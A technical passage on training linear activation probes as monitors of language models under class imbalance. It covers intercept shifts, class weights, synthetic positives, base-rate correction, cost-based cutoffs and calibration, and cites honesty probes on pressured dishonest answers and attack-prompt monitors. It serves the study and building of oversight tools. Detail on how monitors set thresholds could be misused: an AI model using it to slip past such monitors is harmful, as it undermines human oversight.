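Fithian and Hastie give a fictitious medical example in which this reverses a conclusion. Half the population eats oatmeal, and a tenth has a family history of a rare disease. Oatmeal raises the log-odds of disease from −4 to −1 for people with the family history and lowers them from −5 to −10 for everyone else. The regression has only one coefficient for oatmeal, so it cannot represent both effects. The coefficient is 1.4 when the regression is fitted to the whole population, because only people with the family history have probabilities large enough to influence the fit. It is −0.83 when the regression is fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, so oatmeal appears protective. Balancing the sample adds a constant to everyone's log-odds, which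 gives the larger group, people without the family history, more influence on the fit.

The second example is closer to a probe. Positives make up 1% of the data, and each class follows a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. The negatives have equal variance in all directions, while the positives have a small variance along one axis and a large one along the other. Because of this difference, the true log-odds contain squared terms and a linear classifier is misspecified. Training on the original data and on a balanced subsample gave noticeably different boundaries and different precision-recall curves on a large test set. An intercept shift alone could not have changed those curves, because it does not change how the points are ranked.

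The same test applies to a real probe. If its AUROC on a fixed test set changes after retraining at a different ratio, by more than sampling noise would explain, the weights have changed direction and adjusting the intercept will not reproduce the old probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that the training mix affected their probes' AUROC when they had ten or fewer positives, and affected it much less when they had fifty or more. With ten or fewer, misspecification may not be the cause, because so few positives give only a rough estimate of the direction, and extra negatives can change that estimate even if the linear model is correct.

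### More dimensions than examples

The formula also assumes many more training examples than weights, but probes often have far more weights than examples. In a space of D dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to D + 1 points whatever their labels, barring special arrangements such as three points in a line. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained honesty probes on Llama-3.3-70B, whose activation vectors have 8,192 entries, using 340 negatives and sometimes fewer than ten positives. A linear probe could have separated those examples even if their labels had been random.

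With perfectly separated training data, unpenalised logistic regression has no best solution. Multiplying w and b by a number larger than one pushes every training score further towards its correct label and lowers the cross-entropy, so the weights keep growing for as long as training continues. But Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, cite the known result that the direction of the weights converges to the max-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

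The max-margin boundary runs through the middle of the gap between the classes, and its position depends only on the examples at the gap's edges, so the training odds no longer determine the cutoff. Replacing each negative with ten copies would lower the log training odds by 2.30 but would not move the boundary. Collecting new negatives can move it, but the change in log training odds doesn't predict how far.

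Rare positives still fare worse in this setting. Lyu and colleagues simulated 10,000 examples in 4,000 dimensions, with 15% of them positive, and trained a max-margin classifier. On new data, each class's scores followed a bell curve, and the tails that crossed the boundary produced errors. The training data had no errors, because fitting had moved every score that would have fallen short of the margin out to the margin. This moved more than half of the minority class's scores, and that class lost more accuracy on new data than the majority did. They saw the same pattern in 6,377 film reviews, 2% of them in the minority class, using 768 features from the language model BERT. They explain that the two classes share an "overfitting budget", which shifts the minority's margin disproportionately.

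So in the separable case, the formula correctly predicts which class is classified worse, but not by how much. Training scores are also a poor basis for choosing a threshold in this case. A developer who plotted them would see a gap between the classes, and any threshold inside it would give an apparent FPR of zero, but new inputs from each class would fall on both sides of that threshold.

### Penalties on the weights and on the intercept

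In practice most probes avoid infinite weights through regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training. The Python library scikit-learn applies one by default, as scikit-learn's *Linear Models* guide explains. Apart from a constant factor, its standard version minimises

total cross-entropy over the training examples + ‖w‖² / (2C)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The parameter C is 1 by default, and smaller values mean a stronger penalty. The intercept b does not appear in the penalty.

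Because b is not penalized, the average predicted probability over the training examples equals the training ratio at the minimum, however strong the penalty on w. That penalty shrinks the weights, which pulls individual scores towards the average. In the extreme case, w is zero and every input scores π, so a cutoff of 0.5 flags every input if most training examples are positive and none if most are negative.

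A milder penalty can exaggerate the effect of the training ratio. If the penalty halves the slope in the example with two bell curves, so that z = u + b instead of 2u + b, the cutoff on balanced data stays at u = 1 by symmetry, and the FPR is still 15.9%. With 10% positives, the intercept must bring the average prediction to 0.1, which puts the cutoff at about u = 2.9. The FPR is about 0.2% and the TPR about 18%, compared with 1.8% and 46.1% without the penalty. The intercept moves by less than the 2.20 it moves without the penalty, but because the slope is halved, each unit of intercept moves the cutoff twice as far.

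Adding negatives also weakens the regularisation, because each new example adds a term to the total cross-entropy while the penalty stays the same size. A developer who keeps C = 1 and goes from 100 negatives to 9,900, with 100 positives throughout, has changed both the training ratio and the strength of the regularisation. Either could explain a change in the probe's direction.

The choice of solver, the algorithm that finds the minimum, can also matter. Scikit-learn offers six solvers for logistic regression, and according to a table in the guide, only liblinear penalises the intercept, a behaviour the table labels "bad". According to the reference page, scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, liblinear adds a constant feature to every input, treats that feature's weight as the intercept, and regularises it like any other weight. When positives are rare, the intercept needs to be a large negative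 number, and the penalty pulls it towards zero.

The distortion is greatest when there are few positives. If the features carry no information, only the intercept matters. With 3 positives and 1,750 negatives, the correct intercept is −6.37, which scores every input at 0.17%. Liblinear at C = 1 gives −5.34, or 0.48%, nearly three times the correct score. With 30 positives and 17,500 negatives, the ratio is the same, but the penalty has less effect because there is ten times as much data. Liblinear then gives 0.21%.

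A developer can lessen the effect by increasing `intercept_scaling`, the constant value of the artificial feature. Raising it from 1 to 10 makes the penalty on the intercept a hundred times weaker. Choosing another solver avoids the problem. Liblinear was scikit-learn's default until version 0.22, so older code that names no solver may have used it without the developer noticing.

Tyagi and Heimersheim fitted their linear probes with liblinear at C = 1, using as few as one positive example. They also used balanced class weights, which largely cancel the training odds, so the class imbalance shifted the intercept much less.

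### Difference-of-means and discriminant-analysis probes

Some linear probes do not learn an intercept from the training mix. A difference-of-means probe takes the average activation of the positives minus that of the negatives, θ = μ₁ − μ₀, as its direction. Tyagi and Heimersheim describe Marks and Tegmark's version, the mass-mean probe, which scores an input as the sigmoid of θ·x. Ten times as many negatives would make μ₀ more accurate but would not shift it systematically, so the training ratio has no systematic effect on the scores.

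For the same reason, a cutoff of 0.5 has no particular meaning for such a probe. It flags every input with θ·x above zero, so which inputs it flags depends on where the origin lies in activation space. In the example with two bell curves, the negatives are centred at zero, so a cutoff of 0.5 would flag half of them. The developer has to choose a cutoff by hand. The midpoint between the two averages is a natural choice, and in this example it gives the same 15.9% FPR and 84.1% TPR as a logistic probe trained on balanced data.

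Preprocessing can reintroduce the effect of the training ratio. Developers often first subtract the average of all training examples from the activations, and this average lies closer to the larger class. In the same example, with 10% positives, the average lies at u = 0.2, and a cutoff of 0.5 on the centred data gives an FPR of 42%. With 90% positives, it lies at u = 1.8 and the FPR is 3.6%. Fewer positives in training therefore lead to more false alarms here, the reverse of what happens with a logistic probe.

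Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) assumes that both classes are bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. Under that assumption Bayes' rule gives

z = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2) + log [ π / (1 − π) ]

where the raised T turns the difference of the averages into a row, so that the whole product is a single number. The last term is the log of the prior odds, and it stands apart from the direction. If a developer fills it in from the training data, the cutoff at 0.5 moves exactly as it does for a well-specified logistic probe. If she sets π to 50% or to an expected base rate, the training ratio no longer affects the cutoff.

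A two-dimensional example from Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, shows how the prior term affects the formula. The class averages are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), each coordinate has a variance of 0.75, and the covariance between them is 0.25. With equal priors, the formula is z = 3x₁ − x₂. With 80% positives, it becomes z = 3x₁ − x₂ + 1.39, so only the constant changes. A difference-of-means probe would use x₁ alone, since the averages differ only in that coordinate. It ignores the correlation between the coordinates, so it ranks inputs slightly less well, with an AUROC of 0.949 against 0.958.

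Marks and Tegmark also have a variant of their probe that includes Σ⁻¹. It has the same direction as LDA and so ranks examples the same way, and Tyagi and Heimersheim describe the two as equivalent. But the variant's formula, the sigmoid of θᵀΣ⁻¹x, includes neither the midpoint nor the prior odds, so it needs a hand-picked cutoff, as the simpler version does.

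## What class weights, resampling and extra negatives do to a probe

Developers with few positives often rebalance the training data by giving positives more weight, copying them, generating new ones, or discarding negatives. Any of these steps can shift the probe's intercept, which changes the false-positive rate at a cutoff of 0.5. They can also change the direction of the probe's weight vector, and so how it ranks inputs. Choosing a new threshold can correct for the shift in intercept but not for the change in direction.

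### Weighting and resampling step by step

Class weights multiply each example's term in the training loss. With a weight w₁ for positives and w₀ for negatives, the probe minimises

−w₁ Σ log p (over positives) − w₀ Σ log(1 − p) (over negatives)

Take the training examples with activations close to some x, and suppose a share r of them is positive. Their part of the loss is smallest when

p / (1 − p) = (w₁ / w₀) × r / (1 − r)

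So weighting adds the constant log(w₁/w₀) to the log-odds at every x, just as a change in the training ratio does.

The most common choice is scikit-learn's "balanced" setting. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026), a probing study of fiction, gives its formula as

w_c = N / (K·N_c)

where N is the number of training examples, K the number of classes and N_c the number of examples in class c. In that study the 17 words that expressed causality got a weight of 41.89 each, against 0.28 for words in the catch-all class, so one causality word counted as much as 150 of the others. Weights add no information, however, and the paper warns that 17 examples may still be too few for the probe to learn from.

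With two classes, w₁/w₀ equals N₀/N₁, the number of negatives per positive. The log of this ratio exactly cancels the log of the training odds, so the intercept ends up roughly where it would be with a 50/50 training set.

Resampling changes the data instead of the loss. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh et al., 2022) describes three methods. Random undersampling discards negatives at random until both classes are the same size. Random oversampling draws positives with replacement until they match the negatives in number. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates each new positive somewhere on the line between an existing positive and one of its nearest neighbours among the other positives. With the usual five neighbours, SMOTE needs at least six positives.

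Suppose a training set has 10 positives and 990 negatives. The table shows how much each class contributes to the loss under each method, counting an ordinary example as 1.

| Method | Total weight of positives | Total weight of negatives | Distinct examples used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Balanced weights | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Undersampling | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Oversampling | 990 | 990 | 1,000 |

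The last three methods are all meant to give the same cutoff, but undersampling discards 980 of the negatives. The totals also affect regularisation, so at a fixed C the penalty counts 50 times as much after undersampling as with balanced weights.

### More false alarms at 0.5

In the earlier example with two bell curves, balanced weights undo the effect of training on 1% positives. At a cutoff of 0.5, they raise the TPR from 9.7% to 84.1% and the FPR from 0.05% to 15.9%. If 1% of deployment inputs are positive, precision falls from about 67% to 5%.

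Developers usually add class weights because an unweighted probe seems to predict the majority class almost every time. In this example, an unweighted probe with its threshold lowered to 0.01 flags exactly the same inputs as the weighted probe at 0.5.

Small differences in the positive weight can matter at a fixed cutoff even if they don't change the ranking metrics. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) trained a probe to find errors in a model's reasoning steps, with 26% positives and a positive weight of 3. Results were robust for weights from 2 to 5, but the paper evaluates the probe by AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, neither of which depends on the intercept. Weights from 2 to 5 correspond to effective shares of positives in training from 41% to 64%. In the bell-curve example, moving from the low end of that range to the high end would double the FPR at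 a cutoff of 0.5, from 12% to 24%.

If the log-odds are not linear in the activations, class weights can also change the probe's direction, for the reason Fithian and Hastie's examples illustrate. If the training data are perfectly separable and there is no regularization penalty, class weights eventually make no difference, because the probe converges to the max-margin boundary with or without them.

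### What endless negatives do

Negatives are usually easy to collect, so a developer might keep adding them without reweighting. In *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, Owen (2007) studied what happens when the number of positives stays fixed and the number of negatives, N, grows without limit. Under mild conditions, the intercept falls like −log N, while the other weights converge to finite, useful values.

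His simplest example has a single positive at x = 1 and negatives spread along a standard bell curve centred on 0:

| Negatives | Intercept | Weight on x |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.19 | 1.57 |
| 100 | −5.15 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | −7.42 | 1.01 |
| 100,000 | −12.01 | 1.00 |

With 1,000 negatives, an input would need an x of 7.3 to score above 0.5, so this probe would almost never flag an input at that cutoff. It would still rank inputs sensibly. Owen suggests using such a model to decide which suspected frauds to investigate first, since the ratio of two inputs' probabilities stays meaningful even as both approach zero.

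The limit has a surprising property. At the best fit, logistic regression satisfies

Σ (1 − p)·x over positives = Σ p·x over negatives

As negatives pile up, p goes to zero everywhere, so each positive on the left counts fully and the sum depends only on their average, x̄. On the right, p becomes proportional to e^(w·x). The weights therefore settle where

x̄ = Σ e^(w·x)·x / Σ e^(w·x), with both sums over the negatives.

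The vector w is the one for which the average of the negatives, weighted by e^(w·x), equals the average of the positives, x̄. If the negatives are normally distributed with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, then w = Σ₀⁻¹(x̄ − μ₀). This resembles the direction in linear discriminant analysis, but the positives can have any distribution.

Owen checked this on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active. He replaced all 608 with a single point at their average and refitted the regression. The intercept changed a lot, but the new scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with the old ones.

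If the positives fall into two clusters, such as requests for malware and requests for help with phishing, their average may resemble neither. Owen suggests fitting a separate regression to each cluster in that case, and shrinking outliers towards the average or removing them.

His result holds only if the negatives surround x̄ and their distribution doesn't have very heavy tails. When he drew the negatives from the Cauchy distribution, which has extreme outliers, the weight on x shrank towards zero. When he spread them evenly between 0 and 1 and put two positives at 0.5 and 2, so that x̄ was 1.25, the weight kept growing as he added negatives.

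Many probes are far from the limit. A few hundred negatives cannot surround a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions, because they span at most a few hundred dimensions. Owen's setting also doesn't cover probes trained with balanced weights, which keep the intercept from falling. As a result, p doesn't go to zero, and the spread of the positives affects the fit again.

Still, the formula shows why adding negatives has diminishing returns. More negatives improve the estimates of μ₀ and Σ₀, but x̄ remains an average of the same few positives. The simplest case is a difference-of-means probe. If activations have variance σ² per coordinate in both classes, the estimated direction has an error variance of σ²(1/N₁ + 1/N₀) per coordinate. With 5 positives and 5 negatives, this is 0.40σ². Raising the negatives to 1,750 reduces it to about 0.20σ², the same as having 10 of each, and adding more negatives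 cannot reduce it below 0.20σ².

### Spam and honesty probes with very few positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether extra negatives improve real probes. For each number of positives, they compared training on all available negatives with training on only as many negatives as positives.

One task was to recognise spam in the Enron email collection from Gemma-2-9b's activations, with 1,750 negatives. The dataset included only emails that the model classified correctly when asked. The other task was honesty, with 340 negatives, using Llama-3.3-70B's activations on the MASK benchmark. In MASK, a model first answers neutral questions, which establish what it believes, and is then pressured to answer differently, for instance by a mention that the user's boss has a different answer. The probes were applied to the responses given under pressure, and only for questions that the model had first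 answered correctly.

They trained linear probes, attention probes, probes on sparse-autoencoder features (explained below), and probes that compare an input with the average of each class. For the linear and sparse-autoencoder probes, they used balanced class weights after finding that weighting the loss worked better than weighted sampling. The table averages the change from using all the negatives over the five probes with the highest AUROC at 1 to 10 positives. The third dataset, of SMS messages, tests how the spam probes generalise to a different kind of text.

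| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| SMS spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Changing the intercept shifts every score by the same amount. This doesn't affect AUROC or the TPR at 1% FPR, whose threshold shifts with the scores. The changes in these metrics must therefore come from the probe ranking examples better or worse.

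The AUROC gains nearly vanish at 50 to 150 positives, as expected if extra negatives mainly reduce the error in a rough estimate. The TPR gain on MASK doesn't shrink, however, so extra negatives may still help a monitor with a strict limit on false alarms even when they barely improve AUROC.

On SMS messages, the TPR fell in both ranges. Tyagi and Heimersheim call these results inconclusive. One possible explanation is that a probe learns more from 1,750 ordinary emails about what ordinary email looks like than about what separates spam from other messages in general. Extra negatives from a single source could then make a probe more specialised.

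Part of the gain could also come from regularisation. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, the balanced weights add up to 1,755, compared with 10 for 5 examples of each class. The main linear probes used C = 1 in both cases, so the penalty had about 175 times as much weight relative to the loss in the smaller training set. An appendix repeats the comparison with C tuned on a separate balanced pool of examples, which a developer with only 5 positives would not have.

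Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, always balanced the training set when they trained probes at OpenAI to detect harassment and violence. Their harassment test set has 149 positives and 373 negatives. If the training pool had a similar mix, balancing it by undersampling would discard about 60% of the negatives. The results above suggest that this lowers AUROC only slightly when there are hundreds of positives. Tillman and Mossing also plot AUROC against the number of training positives, but because each added positive comes with an added negative, the plot cannot separate the effects of the two.

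### Synthetic positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had gpt-4o-mini write new spam emails based on 1 to 10 real examples. They gave it the real emails and all the synthetic ones so far, and it wrote at most five more at a time. A script rejected any batch that contained duplicates.

The paper contains two different results for how many synthetic examples work best. According to its main text, doubling the number of positives works best for the five best probes, raising AUROC by 0.026 and TPR at 1% FPR by 0.104 on average, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples would. According to a figure caption, tripling works best on average across all 13 probe designs. Both can be true because the averages cover different probes, and the choice between doubling and tripling probably matters less than avoiding much larger factors.

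Performance got worse at ten or twenty times the original number of examples, especially when very few of them were real to begin with. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to learn the style of the synthetic emails, some of which were very similar. Performance suffered most in probes based on similarity to class averages. Synthetic examples with a shared quirk shift the average of the positives, and these probes use little other information. Owen's result implies that an unweighted logistic probe would have the same weakness as the number of negatives grows without limit. Probes on sparse-autoencoder features, however, kept improving even at the highest multiples tested.

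Adding synthetic positives also raises the ratio of positives to negatives in training, unless the developer recomputes the class weights. Without class weights, doubling the positives adds 0.69 to every log-odds score, even if the synthetic examples are as good as real ones.

Language models can easily imitate spam. But Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that the quality of synthetic misbehaviour would be hard to check if only a misaligned superintelligence could produce it.

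### Do sparse autoencoders help under imbalance?

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable concept. A probe could then learn from a few relevant features instead of thousands of activation entries, which might help when positives are scarce.

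Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on activations from Gemma-2-9B at their 19 training ratios from 5% to 95%. They trained several kinds of probe and kept the one with the best AUROC on validation data, as a practitioner might. They first chose among logistic regression and four other standard methods. They then added probes on sparse-autoencoder features to the set and measured whether the chosen probe's AUROC on test data improved.

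It did not improve on average at any of the ratios, and a repeat on Llama-3.1-8B gave the same result. The selection procedure picked sparse-autoencoder probes more often at the extreme ratios, but they performed no better on test data. Choosing between methods is unreliable when positives are scarce. A validation set of 100 examples with 5% positives has only five, so one lucky ranking can decide which method is chosen.

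The experiment compares kinds of probes under imbalance, and it doesn't isolate the value of extra negatives. Its most extreme ratio is also mild compared with that of the spam task, which has one positive among 1,750 negatives (0.06%).

### The objection from clinical prediction

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that class imbalance is not a problem in itself and that correcting for it can do harm. They used three measurements to predict whether ovarian tumours were malignant, training on 2,695 patients, 518 of whom had malignant tumours. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 whether they left the data alone or used undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE.

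The cutoff moved as the theory predicts. At a threshold of 0.5, ordinary logistic regression on the original data caught 31% of malignant tumours with an FPR of 4%. After any of the corrections, the models caught about 70% to 75% with an FPR of roughly 22% to 26%. Lowering the original model's threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had much the same effect.

In simulations with 3 to 24 predictors and 30%, 10% or 1% positives, no correction for class imbalance raised the median AUROC above that of the uncorrected models. Undersampling often lowered it, especially when there were few positives and many predictors. With 1% positives, undersampling 2,500 patients left about 25 of each class.

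The probe results agree with this on undersampling. Tyagi and Heimersheim in effect undersampled the negatives when they trained on equal numbers of each class, and this lowered the AUROC on both main tasks when there were ten or fewer positives. But they also used class weights when they trained on all the negatives, so their comparison doesn't show whether the weights helped. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues did not test weights, and their simulations had at most 24 predictors. Their results therefore don't settle what weights do in thousands of dimensions, where the training data are often separable and the penalty affects the probe's direction.

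Synthetic positives are the clearest exception. SMOTE only interpolates between positives the developer already has, while gpt-4o-mini was trained on a great deal of other spam and can add new information. The effect of resampling in clinical models also varies with the algorithm. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* reports that Welvaars and colleagues found resampling could raise apparent discrimination for some machine-learning methods, though the resulting models often predicted too many events.

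The objection about calibration applies more directly to probes. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues estimated the constant needed to make the tumour models' log-odds right on average. It was close to zero without imbalance correction and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. The log of the training odds, log(518/2,177), is −1.44, so the intercept shift accounts for nearly all the error. Balanced weights shift the intercept by the same amount, and the metrics in the probe experiments above cannot detect it. If a probe with balanced weights is otherwise well calibrated, a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that an input is positive only where half the inputs are positive, and about an 8% chance where 1% are.

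## Correcting probe scores for a different base rate

An operator who knows the base rate can convert a probe's scores to it without retraining. Let π₀ be the positive ratio for which the scores are correct, usually the training ratio, and π the base rate in use. If only the share of positives differs, Bayes' rule gives

corrected odds = original odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

In log-odds, this adds the same constant to every score, so the operator can add it once, to the intercept:

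new intercept = b + log [π / (1 − π)] − log [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

*Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) calls this the prior probability adjuster. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) cites several earlier papers for it, including Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002).

Suppose a probe trained on balanced data gives a prompt a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, the prior odds are 1 to 999, so the corrected odds are 9 to 999 and the corrected score is about 0.009. A corrected score of 0.5 requires original odds of 999 to 1, or a score of 0.999.

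| Original score (balanced training) | Corrected, base rate 10% | Corrected, base rate 1% | Corrected, base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

The share of positives π₀ must be the one the probe effectively learned from. With balanced class weights, it is about 50% regardless of the raw counts. The training data of Kramár and colleagues were 62% positive, so an unweighted logistic probe trained on them would need a constant of −7.40 for a base rate of 0.1%, compared with −6.91 for a probe trained on balanced data.

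Some monitors average token probabilities instead of token log-odds. For these, the operator should correct each prompt's final score, because correcting the token scores before averaging can change how the prompts rank.

If the assumed base rate is wrong, the corrected odds are wrong by nearly the same factor. If the true base rate is 0.2% but the assumed one is 0.1%, the prompt in the example gets a score of 0.9% when its real chance of being an attack is 1.8%. Correcting with an approximate base rate is still usually better than not correcting. Heiser and colleagues tested adjustment methods with class shares known only roughly, and the adjusted scores usually had a lower loss than the originals, though this depended on the size of the shift and how precisely the shares were known.

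### Same ranking, different flags

Like any other shift of the intercept, the correction preserves the ranking of inputs, the AUROC and the TPR at 1% FPR.

The correction changes which inputs the monitor flags only if the operator keeps the same cutoff. In the example with two bell curves, correcting the balanced probe to a base rate of 1% makes it flag the same inputs at a cutoff of 0.5 as the probe trained on 1% positives. If the operator also lowers the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.01, the monitor flags the same inputs as before the correction.

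The alternative is to retrain the probe on data resampled or reweighted to the new base rate. Sipka and colleagues point out that a developer would have to repeat this for every new base rate. Reweighting may also have little effect. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) cites evidence that the effect of reweighting on deep networks fades in later stages of training. Class weights likewise lose their effect on an unpenalised linear probe when the training data are separable.

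### Choosing a cutoff from costs

If the corrected scores are calibrated, an operator can choose a cutoff by comparing costs. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed positive, each measured relative to handling the same input correctly. For an input with probability p of being positive, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_FP, and letting it pass has an expected cost of p·C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

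p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The cutoff is 0.5 if the two errors cost the same and 0.01 if a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. The base rate doesn't appear in this formula because the corrected score already includes it. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the same rule is

likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π

If a calibrated probe was trained on balanced data, the odds given by its original score equal the likelihood ratio. When the base rate is 0.1% and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag inputs with a likelihood ratio above 10.1, which corresponds to an original score of 0.91.

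The next table shows results for the bell-curve probe at several cutoffs on 100,000 inputs, 100 of them positive. The penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 99 for a miss.

| Original cutoff | Corrected cutoff | Positives caught | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 84 | 15,850 | 17,420 |
| 0.91 | 0.01 | 44 | 1,553 | 7,117 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 9,830 |
| No monitor | – | 0 | 0 | 9,900 |

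With the original cutoff of 0.5 on the uncorrected scores, the monitor is worse than having no monitor. That cutoff would be right at this base rate only if a miss were 999 times as bad as a false alarm. A cutoff of 0.5 on the corrected scores is hardly better than no monitor, because that cutoff is right only when the two errors are equally bad.

The formula also shows how much worse a miss is than a false alarm under hand-picked weights. Kramár and colleagues weighted the rate of false alarms on ordinary prompts by 50 and the rate of missed attacks by 5. These weights treat a miss as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm at a base rate of 0.1%, and about 1,000 times as bad at 0.01%.

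Few operators can quantify the harm from a missed attack. They can set a threshold using only the scores of negatives, without estimating the harm from errors or the base rate.

### Checking and repairing calibration

The correction and the cost rule both assume that the original scores are calibrated, and a high AUROC is not evidence that they are. Suppose an overconfident probe triples every log-odds score. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a score of 0.9 becomes 0.9986. Correcting to a base rate of 0.1% then gives 42%, where the original 0.9 would have given 0.9%. As Flores and colleagues put it, AUROC measures how well an ideally calibrated version of the scores would perform, rather than the scores a model gives.

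To check calibration, a developer sorts held-out examples into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with its share of positives. The two should match, so a plot of one against the other should follow the diagonal. A weaker check needs only the overall class shares. Heiser and colleagues call predictions "adjusted" if their average over a dataset equals its share of positives. A monitor with an average score of 20% on traffic where one input in a thousand is positive fails this check. Passing is not enough, because a probe that gives every input the base rate as its score also passes but cannot separate positives from negatives.

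The probes of McKenzie and colleagues mostly scored too low, so most of their calibration curves lie above the diagonal. Calibration was worst on two of the six test sets, one of medical dialogues and one of posts about mental health. The researchers suspect that the result on the medical dialogues is due to the small number of examples per bin, since that test set has only 86 examples. On the mental-health posts, the probes also had a low AUROC compared with other monitors, and the researchers conclude that the probes had not robustly learned what "high-stakes" means there. Language-model monitors were also relatively poorly calibrated, whether finetuned or only prompted.

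Class imbalance is unlikely to explain these low scores. The researchers generated the training examples in high- and low-stakes pairs and balanced the test sets, so positives made up about half of each. A more likely cause is the difference between synthetic training text and real conversations. The curves also come from test sets without ambiguous cases, so calibration on ordinary traffic could differ.

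They wanted to send the examples that the probe was least sure about to a language model that needs more compute. The probe was poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 was not the point of greatest uncertainty, and they chose the examples with scores closest to the median instead. The median is a reasonable guess for the boundary between the classes in a balanced dataset, but with one positive per thousand inputs, the median input is almost certainly negative.

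#### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling is a logistic regression with the probe's score as its only input. On held-out labelled examples, it fits two numbers, a slope a and a constant c, and replaces each log-odds score z with

z′ = a·z + c

The slope corrects scores that are too extreme or not extreme enough, and the constant shifts all the scores. Flores and colleagues note that fitting only the constant is closely related to simple score adjustments such as the base-rate correction. Using the base-rate correction alone therefore assumes that the slope is already right. According to *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026), estimated probabilities are miscalibrated even without any base-rate shift, so correcting only the constant isn't enough.

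Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of being positive never falls as the score rises. It starts with each example's label, 0 or 1, in order of score. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average, and it continues until the values never decrease. On the twenty prompts from the earlier example, it gives these results:

| Original scores | Calibrated score |
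|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.30 to 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 1 |

With so few examples, the result is crude. The top group contains two attacks and no harmless prompts, so its score is 1, and no base-rate correction can lower a score of exactly 1. The method also creates ties, such as the one between the attack at 0.60 and the harmless prompt at 0.70. Platt scaling keeps the ranking as long as the slope is positive, and it needs fewer examples because it fits only two numbers. It can be wrong if the true curve is not logistic.

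After a probe is calibrated, π₀ is the positive ratio of the calibration data, so using the training ratio would correct for the wrong shift. For example, if a developer calibrated a probe on the threshold-setting data of Kramár and colleagues, which were 5.5% positive, the constant for a base rate of 0.1% would be −4.06, whatever the training ratio had been.

Calibration matters most near the cutoff. Flores and colleagues point out that decisions are still optimal if each input's true probability is on the same side of the cutoff as its score. If the base rate is uncertain, the scores need to be right over a wider range. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm and the base rate is between 0.01% and 1%. The right cutoff on a balanced probe's original score then ranges from 0.5 at the highest base rate to 0.99 at the lowest.

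Extreme scores are hard to check. At a base rate of 0.1%, a corrected score of 0.5 corresponds to an original score of 0.999 on a balanced dataset. Only one in a thousand examples with that original score should be negative. To confirm with 95% confidence that the share of negatives is no higher, a developer would need about 3,000 examples with such scores and no negatives among them. Most probe test sets are much smaller.

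A developer can also fix calibration and correct for the base rate in one step. Podkopaev and Ramdas reweight held-out examples to match the class shares in deployment, then calibrate the scores in bins. If those shares are unknown, their method estimates them from unlabelled inputs.

### Estimating an unknown base rate

The most direct way to estimate the base rate is to label a random sample of traffic, but the sample must be large when positives are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 inputs contains about three positives. If reviewers find exactly three, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%.

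The alternative is to infer the base rate from the probe's output on unlabelled traffic. The share of inputs that a monitor flags overstates the base rate when positives are rare, because most of the flags are false alarms. If the TPR and FPR are known, the operator can correct for this. González and colleagues start from the formula for the share of inputs flagged, or alarm rate, which is TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π), and solve it for π:

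π = (alarm rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

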